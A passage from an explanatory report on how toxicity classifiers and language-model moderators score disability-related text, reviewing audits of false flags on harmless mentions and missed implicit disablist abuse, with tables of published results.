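Researchers can get round part of this by measuring disability first, then bullying, then mental health. *The Role of Disability in the Relationship Between Mental Health and Bullying* (Augustine, Bjereld and Turner, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that did so, all of which recorded children's disabilities or early symptoms by the age of ten. Ten of the 12 suggested that children who had such disabilities or symptoms and were also bullied went on to have worse mental health. But the review defined disability broadly. Most of the studies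 counted early symptoms such as irritability or aggression, which may simply be the first signs of the later mental health problems. Five studies looked at diagnosed disorders, all of them neurodevelopmental conditions such as ADHD, and only three of those supported the link. The review covered bullying at school and included no study of online abuse. None of the other research discussed here tracked disabled people over time as they experienced online abuse either.

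Offline bullying remains the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the same children often face both. Fridh and colleagues' adjustment for school bullying is reassuring, but they also cite a large Finnish study that followed pupils over time and found that online victimisation led to more depression only in combination with traditional bullying. Under that study's strict definition, just 0.5% of pupils were victims online but not offline, so it may have missed a real effect in such a small group. Another longitudinal study they cite did find a separate effect of online abuse. Earlier bullying could also explain some of the distress seen in adults. *Relationships Among Childhood Bullying, Academic Satisfaction, and Mental Health Outcomes* found that disabled adults who reported more bullying in childhood had more current symptoms of depression and anxiety. Alhaboby and colleagues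 relied on simple cross-tabulations, which don't adjust for bullying at school.

Online harassment probably makes some disabled people's mental health worse. Longitudinal research supports such an effect in young people generally, it would be odd if disabled people were exempt, and interviewees give believable accounts of how it happens. The size of the effect is unknown, as is how much of it comes from disablist language rather than stalking, threats or workplace disputes.

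### Abuse that moderation missed

None of the studies discussed here links abuse missed by a moderation system to anyone's health. The researchers asked victims what had happened to them, but not whether a classifier had scored the messages, whether anyone had reported them, or how long they stayed online. The 61% from the British survey therefore does not measure the harm caused by under-moderation.

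Much of that harassment came through channels that no moderator reviewed, so even a perfect classifier on Facebook would have missed it. Facebook was the most common channel, named by 43 of the 68 victims, but 27 received personal emails, 27 received text messages (a category that included WhatsApp) and 26 received phone calls.

Health researchers and developers also count different things. A false negative rate is the share of abusive comments that a classifier misses, whereas health surveys count people. The British survey counted only people who had faced repeated contact. One interviewee woke up to hundreds of Twitter notifications from at least two dozen people after a user with 7,000 followers singled her out for abuse. A better classifier might have caught half of those messages, but nobody has measured whether halving the number of messages halves the harm.

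## Why do classifiers flag harmless mentions of disability?

A toxicity classifier can treat a group's name as a sign of abuse because it learns from comments that annotators have labelled, and some groups are mentioned in those comments mostly by people attacking them. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a collection of social media posts used to train and test classifiers, for sentences containing neutral words for minorities. Annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech. A model trained on such posts could classify most of these sentences correctly by flagging every one that contains such a word.

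In Jigsaw's own tests, published in 2018, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Google researchers reported the same pattern for disability in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but it gave "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Even "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" scored 0.54.

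A site with a threshold of 0.70 would leave all of these sentences up, but a site with a threshold of 0.50 would flag both sentences about mental illness. A high score can matter even below the threshold, because some sites use scores to decide which posts moderators check first, or to ask people to reconsider a comment before they post it. A deaf user might then wait longer for approval, or get a warning for mentioning deafness.

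### Putting 56 phrases into 1,000 sentences

Results from a few short sentences could be due to chance, so Hutchinson and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, which changes only the words that name a group and measures how much the score changes. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, such as "a deaf person" or "a person with depression". They then subtracted the original score from the new one. For example, if "She starts a new job on Monday" scored 0.05 and "A deaf person starts a new job on Monday" scored 0.09, the difference would be 0.04.

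The researchers used guidelines from three American organisations to sort the phrases into recommended and non-recommended. Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average, and non-recommended phrases by 0.057.

An average rise of 0.007 is close to nothing. For deafness, the recommended phrases raised the score by 0.03 in Reddit sentences, whereas changing "I am a person" to "I am a deaf person" raised it by 0.36. This is probably because a Reddit sentence contains more words that can affect the score. The short sentences produced the paper's most striking result, but they exaggerate the effect on a typical comment. A rise of 0.03 changes the decision only if the comment was already within 0.03 of the threshold. But people also write very short comments about themselves, for instance when they join a group or ask for advice, and the short sentences may be a better guide to how those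 are scored.

The averages also hide large differences between disabilities:

| Disability named | Recommended phrases | Non-recommended phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cognitive (dyslexia, ADHD) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Deafness | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mental illness | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Blindness | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 |
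| No disability | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For blindness and chronic illness, the recommended wording scored slightly worse than the wording that the guidelines advise against. However, some of these figures come from a single phrase. "A blind person" is the only recommended phrase for blindness, so the 0.04 might be due more to the word "blind" than to blind people as a subject.

The non-recommended list contains slurs, which arguably should raise the score, and "a deaf and dumb person", in which "dumb" is an insult on its own. But it also contains "an epileptic person", "a paraplegic" and "a disabled person", the form that many British campaigners prefer. The average of 0.057 therefore combines some correct detection of offensive words with some unfair treatment of ordinary ones.

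Replacing a pronoun can also change a sentence's meaning. "He can't be trusted with children" is an accusation against one man, but "A person with schizophrenia can't be trusted with children" expresses prejudice about a whole group, and a good classifier should score it higher. Hutchinson and colleagues chose their sentences at random, so some of the score increases may be correct. The new phrases are also longer than "he" and can make a sentence clumsy, but length alone probably matters little, because "a person without a disability" left the average score almost unchanged.

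### Homelessness, guns and drugs

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for the source of these associations in Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition on reducing this kind of bias. Annotators had checked about 405,000 of the comments for mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 that mentioned mental illness, annotators had labelled 1,030 (21%) as toxic, compared with 8% of comments in the whole collection.

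In these training comments, a mention of mental illness is some evidence of toxicity. About 21% of the comments that mention it are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier trained on them makes a mistake when it keeps relying on that evidence even though the rest of the sentence is plainly harmless, as it was in most of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness.

But tripling the odds doesn't account for Perspective's scores. If "I am a person" scores 0.08, tripling the odds would give "I am a person with mental illness" a score of about 0.21. That sentence scored 0.62, which implies odds almost 19 times as high. The comparison is rough because Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62 readers in 100 would object. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model learned more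 than the share of toxic comments.

Some of the rest may come from the subjects that people discuss alongside mental illness. Hutchinson and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with comments that didn't. Each group had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Scores above 1.96 were statistically significant. "Homeless" scored 12.2, "help" 9.7, "treatment" 9.6, "guns" 8.4, "drugs" 6.2 and "police" 4.8.

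The exact scores are less certain than they look, because the researchers had to repeat each toxic comment nearly four times on average to balance the groups. The pattern is still plausible. After a mass shooting, for example, many people argue about mental illness and guns in the same comment. Language models learn what a word means partly from the words around it, so a model trained on such arguments may associate "mental illness" with violence and crime, even in a post about someone's therapy.

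A different problem is that other disabilities hardly appear at all. Civil Comments has three further categories (physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, and other disability), each with fewer than 100 examples. In a slightly larger selection of the same data, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) counts 5,522 comments about disability of any kind and 58,274 about women. A classifier can't learn much about how people ordinarily use the word "deaf" from a few dozen comments.

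A classifier may flag harmless mentions of disability because of what it learned before it saw any toxicity labels. Many classifiers, including later versions of Perspective, are built on BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of general text. Hutchinson and colleagues had BERT fill in the blank in sentences such as "A deaf person is ___", and used a Google tool to judge whether the suggested words were negative. They were negative 28% of the time for deaf people and 35% for people with mobility impairments, compared with 18% for people without a disability. The most frequent negative suggestion was "punished", followed by "forbidden" and "cursed". But for people with Down's syndrome, the figure was only 9%.

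These results make biased training data a likely explanation, but they don't prove it. Hutchinson and colleagues didn't retrain Perspective on more balanced comments to see whether the scores fell. They also had no way to separate the effect of the annotators' labels from that of BERT's pretraining text.

### An autistic neighbour with a butterfly garden

In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) tested whether other tools have the same fault. They built a set of test sentences called the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS) from ten templates, such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden" and "I am a ___ student". The blanks take clinical terms (such as "hearing loss" or "depression"), everyday terms ("deaf", "blind", "autistic", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped"), terms for non-disabled people,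 or ordinary adjectives. The paper's abstract says BITS has 1,126 sentences, but the body says 1,560. The revised version in *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) has 1,920.

Four of the six tools tested measure sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), usually on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two are versions of Toxic-BERT, a free classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the disability terms changed the average score, compared with the same sentences without any group term.

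| Tool | Measures | Clinical terms | Everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | sentiment | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| TextBlob | sentiment | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| DistilBERT | sentiment | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Google Cloud | sentiment | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | toxicity | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | toxicity | +0.01 | +0.10 |

The sentiment results are larger but less informative about moderation, because a sentence can be sad without being abusive. VADER relies on a list of words and their emotional weight, so it is unsurprising that "depression" was one of the two clinical terms that lowered its scores most. The lower scores are still a fault if a company uses VADER to gauge opinion of a disability charity, but they don't mean that anyone's post would be removed.

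The clinical terms barely changed the toxicity classifiers' scores, while the everyday terms changed them modestly. An average over five terms may hide a much larger effect for one or two of them. Venkit and Wilson found that "autistic" and "mentally handicapped" scored as the most toxic. Many people find "mentally handicapped" offensive, so a higher score for it is defensible. Many autistic people call themselves "autistic", but others use the word as an insult, and the classifier has apparently learned that use.

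The "unbiased" version did no better than the original on these terms, even though its developers had trained it on Jigsaw's competition data to reduce bias. That data may have contained too few relevant examples to correct the model, since comments about autism would mostly fall into categories with fewer than 100 examples each.

Venkit and colleagues also put the terms into real tweets and Reddit posts about disability. With everyday disability terms, the original Toxic-BERT gave an average toxicity score of 0.48 and the "unbiased" version gave 0.25, compared with 0.07 and 0.04 for ordinary adjectives. The 0.48 is doubtful because the 2021 paper, which used the same number of altered sentences, reported 0.30 for tweets and 0.22 for Reddit posts, and no average of those comes to 0.48. The 0.25 matches the earlier results and is safer to quote.

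### Do the old scores still hold?

The 2020 scores are out of date because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 short texts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number it rated as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a fall of 49%, but these counts work out to 46%.) Only 232 texts moved from harmless to toxic.

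Pozzobon and colleagues didn't break their results down by the group mentioned, so their results don't show whether "I am a deaf person" is among the sentences that now score lower. A 2024 audit of five moderation APIs by Hartmann and colleagues gives some reason to think it might be. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of statements about minorities, including disabled people. Google Cloud's classifier wrongly flagged as many as 99% of the harmless sentences about its worst groups, which included disabled people. Across the five services, "disabled" and "mentally" were among the words that made harmless sentences more likely to be labelled as hate.

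The same audit included a new perturbation test, but Hartmann and colleagues found too few suitable sentences in HateXplain to draw any firm conclusion about disabled people. They also used template sentences that Jigsaw published in 2018, which they wrote contained no disability examples. However, Proebsting and colleagues count 4,542 disability sentences in what appears to be the same set, so the audit could probably have used it to test disability.

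No published study seems to have repeated the 2020 test on a current version of Perspective. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models for disability harms, still cites Hutchinson and colleagues as its evidence that toxicity classifiers are biased against mentions of disability. The test can be repeated only until 31 December, when Jigsaw will switch Perspective off. The 56 phrases and 1,000 sentences would take about 57,000 queries, or less than 16 hours at the standard rate of one query per second. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will be useful for comparisons, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to change a word in one of those texts and score it again.

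For newer systems, the best evidence comes from Proebsting and colleagues. They tested Perspective, Google Cloud and OpenAI's moderation service. They also tested two language models, Anthropic's Claude and Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama adapted for moderation, by instructing them to act as moderators. They measured "speech suppression" by dividing the false positive rate for texts about one group by the rate for all texts. If a system flags 4% of all harmless texts and 8% of harmless texts about disability, the ratio is 2.

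The systems were more likely than average to flag harmless texts about disability, with slight variation between systems. The same was true of harmless texts about six of the other eight groups, including men and white people, but not of those about Christians or straight people. The systems made fewer of these mistakes on film plots, television summaries and similar longer texts than on traditional collections of online comments.

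The reasons for the flags had also changed. Systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm or health content, whereas they flagged texts about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Google's service has a category called "health", and a high score there doesn't indicate abuse. For services that return several scores, Proebsting and colleagues used the highest one, whatever its category, so a website that ignores the health score would wrongly flag fewer posts about disability than their method suggests. A self-harm flag is more serious, since a platform might well hide a post about living with depression if its software mistakes it for one about suicide.

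These tests cover models from 2024, so they may not apply to the language models that platforms are installing now. The results for Toxic-BERT are more likely to still apply, because anyone can download the model, and a website that runs the version Venkit and colleagues tested will get the same scores for "autistic". Toxic-BERT is part of Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify's documentation includes a warning about bias towards "already vulnerable minority groups". A website that replaces Perspective with Detoxify this month may flag more harmless posts about autism than before.

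## Why do classifiers miss abuse aimed at disabled people?

Classifiers react strongly to slurs and group names, but a lot of disablist language contains neither. Some of it still raises the score, but not enough to reach the threshold. A platform can fix this much more easily than a failure to raise the score at all.

### What the audit of five services found

The broadest evidence on commercial services comes from the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who sent about five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024. They ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results. Two of their four datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly open hostility, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes and jokes. Half the texts in each test were hateful and half harmless.

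For disability, they report AUCs on two of the datasets, based on 1,048 texts from Civil Comments and 882 from ToxiGen. They used a "pinned" AUC, which mixes the texts about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, so a high value partly reflects how well a service ranks texts that have nothing to do with disability. The table shows these AUCs beside the false negative rates (FNRs) for all groups combined.

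| Service | AUC for disability, Civil Comments | AUC for disability, ToxiGen | FNR for all groups, Civil Comments | FNR for all groups, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.96 | 0.80 | 8% | 52% |
| Google Cloud | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 0.67 | 0.68 | 28% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 0.93 | 26% | 56% |
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.82 | 21% | 75% |

The 56% figure for OpenAI comes from *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a shorter first version of the audit. The 2025 paper gives 33%, but that doesn't match the accuracy reported in the same row, while 56% nearly does.

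Google's service had AUCs below 0.5, so it ranked texts worse than chance. On ToxiGen, though, its main error on sentences about disability was flagging harmless ones rather than missing abuse.

The high values on Civil Comments also need some caution, because Amazon's 0.96 and Perspective's 0.95 may show how well the services handle comments they were trained on. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published the dataset. In the 2024 version, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the same data, because the results were nearly perfect. ToxiGen is probably the fairer test, even though a language model wrote part of it.

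Hartmann and colleagues write that disability is among the groups with significantly less accurate moderation, but their AUCs support this only for Google. Across the other four services on ToxiGen, disability has the second-highest average AUC of the eight groups, just behind women. They also write that most services often fail to detect hate against disabled people, but they give no false negative rate for disability alone, so we can't tell how often this happens.

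### Ranked correctly, but below the threshold

A service can have a high AUC and still miss most abuse, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to six invented comments:

| Comment | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would hire you if they had a choice." | abusive | 0.55 |
| "Disabled on Monday, dancing by Friday." | abusive | 0.45 |
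| "Must be nice to get paid for staying in bed." | abusive | 0.35 |
| "I'm autistic and I work nights." | harmless | 0.25 |
| "My new wheelchair arrives on Friday." | harmless | 0.15 |
| "Is there a hearing loop in the hall?" | harmless | 0.05 |

Every abusive comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the site uses a threshold of 0.70, so it flags nothing and the FNR is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would prevent every error.

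Perspective's results on ToxiGen look a lot like this. Across all groups its AUC was 0.83, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, probably with only a modest increase in wrongly flagged harmless sentences. Microsoft's service did worse overall, with an AUC of 0.67. It missed 64% of the hateful sentences while also flagging 16% of the harmless ones, and no threshold would make it good.

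Lowering the threshold on a real site also causes new errors, because the same threshold usually applies to every comment. At 0.30, the site in the example would start to remove complaints about referees and politicians that score 0.40. An AUC calculated mostly from texts about disability won't reflect those errors.

Even a classifier that works exactly as intended is likely to give implicit disablism low scores, because many readers don't recognise an accusation of faking as abuse. If only three readers in ten see anything wrong with "Must be nice to get paid for staying in bed", Perspective should give it a score of about 0.30. A site with a threshold of 0.70 in effect acts only when a large majority of readers would object.

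### Blunt hate in template sentences

Older tests mostly used explicit hate. HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) consists of short sentences that each test one ability, such as coping with negation. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the results, freely available models were biased in how they treated several groups, including disabled people, but Perspective showed no systematic bias against any particular group. HateCheck didn't cover implicit hate, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle comments like "You're so inspiring".

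More recently, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger test of the same general kind in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They combined 125 names for groups, 13 of which referred to disabilities, with 55 hateful phrases to make sentences such as "All [group] are a plague on society", often followed by a call for action or violence. They gave the sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large). They then put the systems' hate ratings for each sentence on a scale from 0 to 1.

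Hateful sentences about disabled people scored 0.719 on average across the seven systems. Hate against the groups that moderation research has studied most scored a little higher: sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786), gender (0.769) and religion (0.737). The other seven categories scored lower, including immigration status (0.686), age (0.599) and class (0.576).

Even this small gap may not reflect how the systems treat disability. Most of the names for racial groups on the list are slurs, but only two of the names for disabled people are marked as slurs, though the list also includes "cripples" and "imbeciles". Slurs tend to raise scores, so a category with fewer of them would have a lower average. It would be fairer to compare "blind people" with, say, "Latinos", but the published category averages don't allow that.

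The choice of system made a bigger difference. Across all groups, the hateful sentences averaged 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.514 with Perspective. A site that used Perspective with a threshold of 0.70 would probably let through a large share of sentences that almost anyone would call hateful. The thresholds differ too. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the results that Mistral's service flags a text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. A disabled person could therefore report the same sentence on two websites and find that one had already removed it automatically and the other had not flagged it.

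However, a high average score isn't always a good sign. Mistral's service also gave positive sentences about blind people an average score above 0.1, while most of the systems averaged below 0.02 for positive sentences in general.

### No slur and no group name

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find out why the five APIs missed hateful texts. SHAP hides words in many combinations, rescores the text each time and estimates how much each word contributed to the score. They found that the APIs relied heavily on the names of groups and often missed hateful sentences that contained no such name or an unfamiliar one.

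Two of the researchers then read 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain and assigned each one a likely reason. Implicit hate was the most common reason for every service, at 19% to 28% of the misses. In another 15% to 22%, the writer phrased the hate as a neutral description. In 8% to 15%, the text referred to its target indirectly. They don't break these figures down by group, but abuse of disabled people can easily take all three forms. Eugenic remarks can read like statements about biology, and someone can sneer at "the blue badge brigade" (people with a British disabled parking permit) without using the word "disabled".

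The readers also disagreed with some of the labels. They found no hate in 7% to 12% of the supposed misses, and in another 12% to 18% they couldn't decide, or couldn't tell why the service had failed. The FNRs in the first table therefore probably count some harmless texts as misses.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the live-streaming platform Twitch, provides more direct evidence, including figures for disability. The researchers tested AutoMod, which holds back chat messages before viewers see them. Streamers can switch on separate filters for different kinds of hate. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers had bots post comments from public datasets into private test streams, with each filter at its strictest setting. The table shows the share of the relevant hateful comments that each filter caught.

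| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22% | 44% | 3% | 11% |
| Misogyny | 27% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32% | 25% | 6% | 18% |

The disability filter has the worst overall result, but it did better than any other filter on DynaHate, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. Its overall result is low largely because of the mix of comments. To bring it down to 11%, at least 60% of the disability comments must have come from ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implicit and every filter failed almost completely. With all four filters on, AutoMod blocked hate against people with mental disabilities more often than hate against most other groups. So Twitch's filters don't seem to be worse at catching disablist hate in particular, but they miss most implicit hate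 and give little protection to anyone who mainly faces that kind.

Shukla and colleagues then took 110 offensive, slur-free comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the ordinary name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Nothing else in the comments had changed, so the slurs must have made the difference. The comments covered various groups, but there is no obvious reason why disability would be an exception.

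Some other software misses less hate. In the same study, seven freely available language models, given Twitch's own rules as an instruction, caught between 72% and 86% of hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. Several of the models were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison covers hate of every kind, so it doesn't show how well the models recognise disablist comments. AutoMod also has to work on live chat, so it must respond quickly.

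### "Brave" and "lucky"

Some words lower the score a classifier gives to hateful text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, "lucky" was among the five words in ToxiGen that did most to make OpenAI's, Google's and Perspective's services pass hateful sentences. "Brave" had the same effect on Amazon's service, and "health" on Microsoft's and OpenAI's. The two readers who reviewed the missed texts attributed 4% to 9% of the misses to positive words.

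A classifier could easily learn this from its training data, since most people who write "brave" or "lucky" are being kind. But demeaning praise of disabled people uses the same words. "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability" and "You're lucky anyone married you" each contain a word on the list. Kind words probably help to hide disablist comments more than most other hate, because racists don't often call their targets brave. This is an inference, since the SHAP results cover all the groups in ToxiGen together, and the audit did not compare how often these words appeared in missed comments about disability and about other groups. Across all groups, positive words account for fewer than one in ten misses, so they aren't the main cause.

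Positive words can outweigh even a slur. Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, OpenAI's moderation service gave these sentences scores between 0.02 and 0.14, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were between 0.86 and 1.00. OpenAI's service seems to have given more weight to the praise, and Claude more to the slur.

### Insults that began as diagnoses

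"Idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" were once medical categories of intellectual disability, and "lame" and "dumb" describe impairments that people still have. Most people who use these words today aren't thinking of disabled people. Some disabled people object to them anyway, because the insult depends on the idea that being disabled is bad.

Software handles such words unevenly. Annotators will usually mark a comment that calls an excuse "lame" as harmless because it criticises the excuse, and a classifier trained on their labels will do the same. But Amazon's and Microsoft's services clearly treat "dumb" as hostile, since in the SHAP results it was among the words that did most to make them flag harmless sentences. A service may also detect hostility but miss the link to disability. If a site acts only on Perspective's "identity attack" score, and not its "insult" score, it may well leave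 up a comment that calls someone a moron.

None of these audits measured how often services let insults of this kind through. That would be hard to measure because people would first have to agree whether "That excuse was lame" is abuse of disabled people or just a rude remark about an excuse. If annotators think it is harmless, a classifier that lets it through has made no mistake by their standard.

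### Comments that depend on who receives them

A stranger who writes "Funny how you can walk when you want to" to a wheelchair user is accusing them of faking their disability, but a father might write the same sentence to his lazy teenage son as a joke. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to treat both messages alike, and it will normally allow them because most people who mention walking mean no harm.

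Shukla and colleagues tested whether Twitch's AutoMod takes the conversation into account. They first posted 100 hateful comments, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless comments, it blocked the same 35. They conclude that AutoMod assesses each message separately. That may well be true, but the test is weak evidence for it, because unrelated harmless comments shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a hateful one. A better test would be to post the same ambiguous remark after two different messages, one of which makes it abusive.

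Standard datasets mostly can't test this either, because they consist of single texts. Hartmann and colleagues also kept only texts on which at least three annotators agreed. An annotator who sees the remark about walking without the photo or thread will probably mark it as harmless or disagree with the others, so it either counts as harmless or drops out of the test. The published FNRs therefore leave out most abuse of this kind, and the true rate for implicit disablism could be considerably higher.

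Giving classifiers more information should help. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which moderation improved when the model also received details about the sender or the conversation, and they recommend adding the recipient and the forum's topic. For abuse aimed at disabled people, information about the recipient probably matters most. But a platform could supply this only if it knew which users were disabled, and many disabled people would reasonably not want it to keep such a record.

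### Polite prejudice and too few examples

Toxicity classifiers probably have the most trouble with prejudiced texts in which nobody is rude. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, studied this kind of prejudice in hiring. They asked six language models to write conversations between two managers about a job candidate, and varied the candidate's disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste. The job was either schoolteacher or software developer. The models produced 2,820 conversations, including some about a candidate with none of these characteristics.

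The researchers checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, including treating the candidate as helpless, praising them as an inspiration, crediting them with special powers because of their disability, and valuing them mainly for the company's diversity figures. At least one of the eight appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of those conversations.

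The 99.7% figure depends on broad definitions. One harm, "technoableism", covers remarks like "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else". Another covers an offer of assistive technology and a dedicated assistant. Some disabled people would find such remarks patronising, but an employer who has to make adjustments for a blind teacher can hardly avoid discussing equipment. A very high total was also likely because a conversation counted if it contained just one of the eight harms. People labelled only 165 of the conversations and GPT-5 labelled the rest. Because each conversation was checked for eight harms, even occasional labelling mistakes could inflate the total.

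The finding that the moderation tools failed is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Some of the remarks were plainly prejudiced, such as a manager's worry that parents "might be unsure about a blind teacher". But neither tool was designed to detect discrimination in hiring, and a courteous remark isn't toxic by Perspective's definition. A company that runs a chatbot's answers through a toxicity filter therefore can't take a clean result as proof that the chatbot isn't biased against disabled people.

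The same study offers some evidence that software could learn to recognise this kind of language. Phutane and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama on the 2,655 conversations that GPT-5 had labelled, and tested it on 60 others that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 depending on the harm. A model far smaller than the leading ones reached these scores with a few thousand examples and a written definition of each harm. However, the test conversations came from the same collection as the training examples. The model might do much worse on social media comments, which are shorter, messier and ruder.

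Hartmann and colleagues also attribute missed hate against disabled people to a shortage of labelled examples. This is plausible because the datasets used for training contain few comments about most disabilities, but they couldn't test it because companies don't disclose all their training data. They could show, for Asian and Latino people but not for disabled people, that some services gave lower scores to sentences that named the group, which suggests that the services had seen too few hateful examples.

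## Do language models judge disablist language as disabled people do?

On average, language models judge disablist language fairly similarly to disabled people. In the most direct comparison, three of four LLMs gave disablist comments toxicity ratings that were closer to disabled people's than non-disabled people's ratings were. But platforms have to judge individual comments, and on some of these the models and disabled people disagreed completely. Disabled people also disagree with one another, so a model that matches one group's judgement may not match another's.

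### 200 comments and nine sets of ratings

Phutane and colleagues compared how models and people judged their collection of 200 social media comments, 175 of them disablist and 25 harmless. They ran every comment through three classifiers: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. They also gave the comments to four LLMs: GPT-4 Turbo (2023), Gemini Flash (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Llama 3.1 (2024). They recruited 130 disabled people, all living in the United States, and 60 non-disabled people, each of whom rated up to ten comments.

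The people and the LLMs scored each comment from 1 to 10 for how toxic it was and, separately, for how ableist it was. The researchers ran each LLM 20 times, varying the order of the comments and parts of the instruction, and averaged the results. The classifiers don't score ableism. For toxicity, the researchers used the highest score each classifier returned in any category.

| Rater | Toxicity, disablist comments | Toxicity, harmless comments | Ableism, disablist comments | Ableism, harmless comments |
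|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |

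Llama's toxicity ratings for the disablist comments didn't differ significantly from disabled people's. Claude and GPT-4 rated them somewhat lower, and only Gemini rated them lower than non-disabled people did.

Some LLMs scored disablist comments much higher when asked about ableism than when asked about toxicity. GPT-4's average rose by about 1.5 points and Claude's by 1.7, while disabled people gave almost the same score for both questions. The models probably rated many polite remarks as ableist but not very toxic because the remarks weren't rude. A platform that asks an LLM only whether a comment is "toxic" may therefore miss disablist language that the same model would catch if asked about ableism.

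Claude rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did, by 1.1 points for disablist comments and 1.4 points for harmless ones. A higher threshold for flagging comments would largely correct for this, but not for a model's large errors on individual comments.

Disabled raters gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Other models made the opposite error with a post saying that the m-word, a term for people with dwarfism, is a slur that still affects them today. The post is counter-speech, which quotes or describes abuse to oppose it. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism, close to the minimum, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A site that used either model with a threshold of 5 would act against the person who posted it for objecting to a slur.

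Phutane and colleagues chose these examples for their large gaps. The LLMs rated 118 of the 175 disablist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, but the ratings differed by more than two standard deviations for only 20 comments. The scores for single comments are also imprecise, because the researchers collected only six or seven ratings of each kind per comment (1,300 for 200 comments). One more rater could have changed a comment's average noticeably.

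### Why the classifiers look worse than they are

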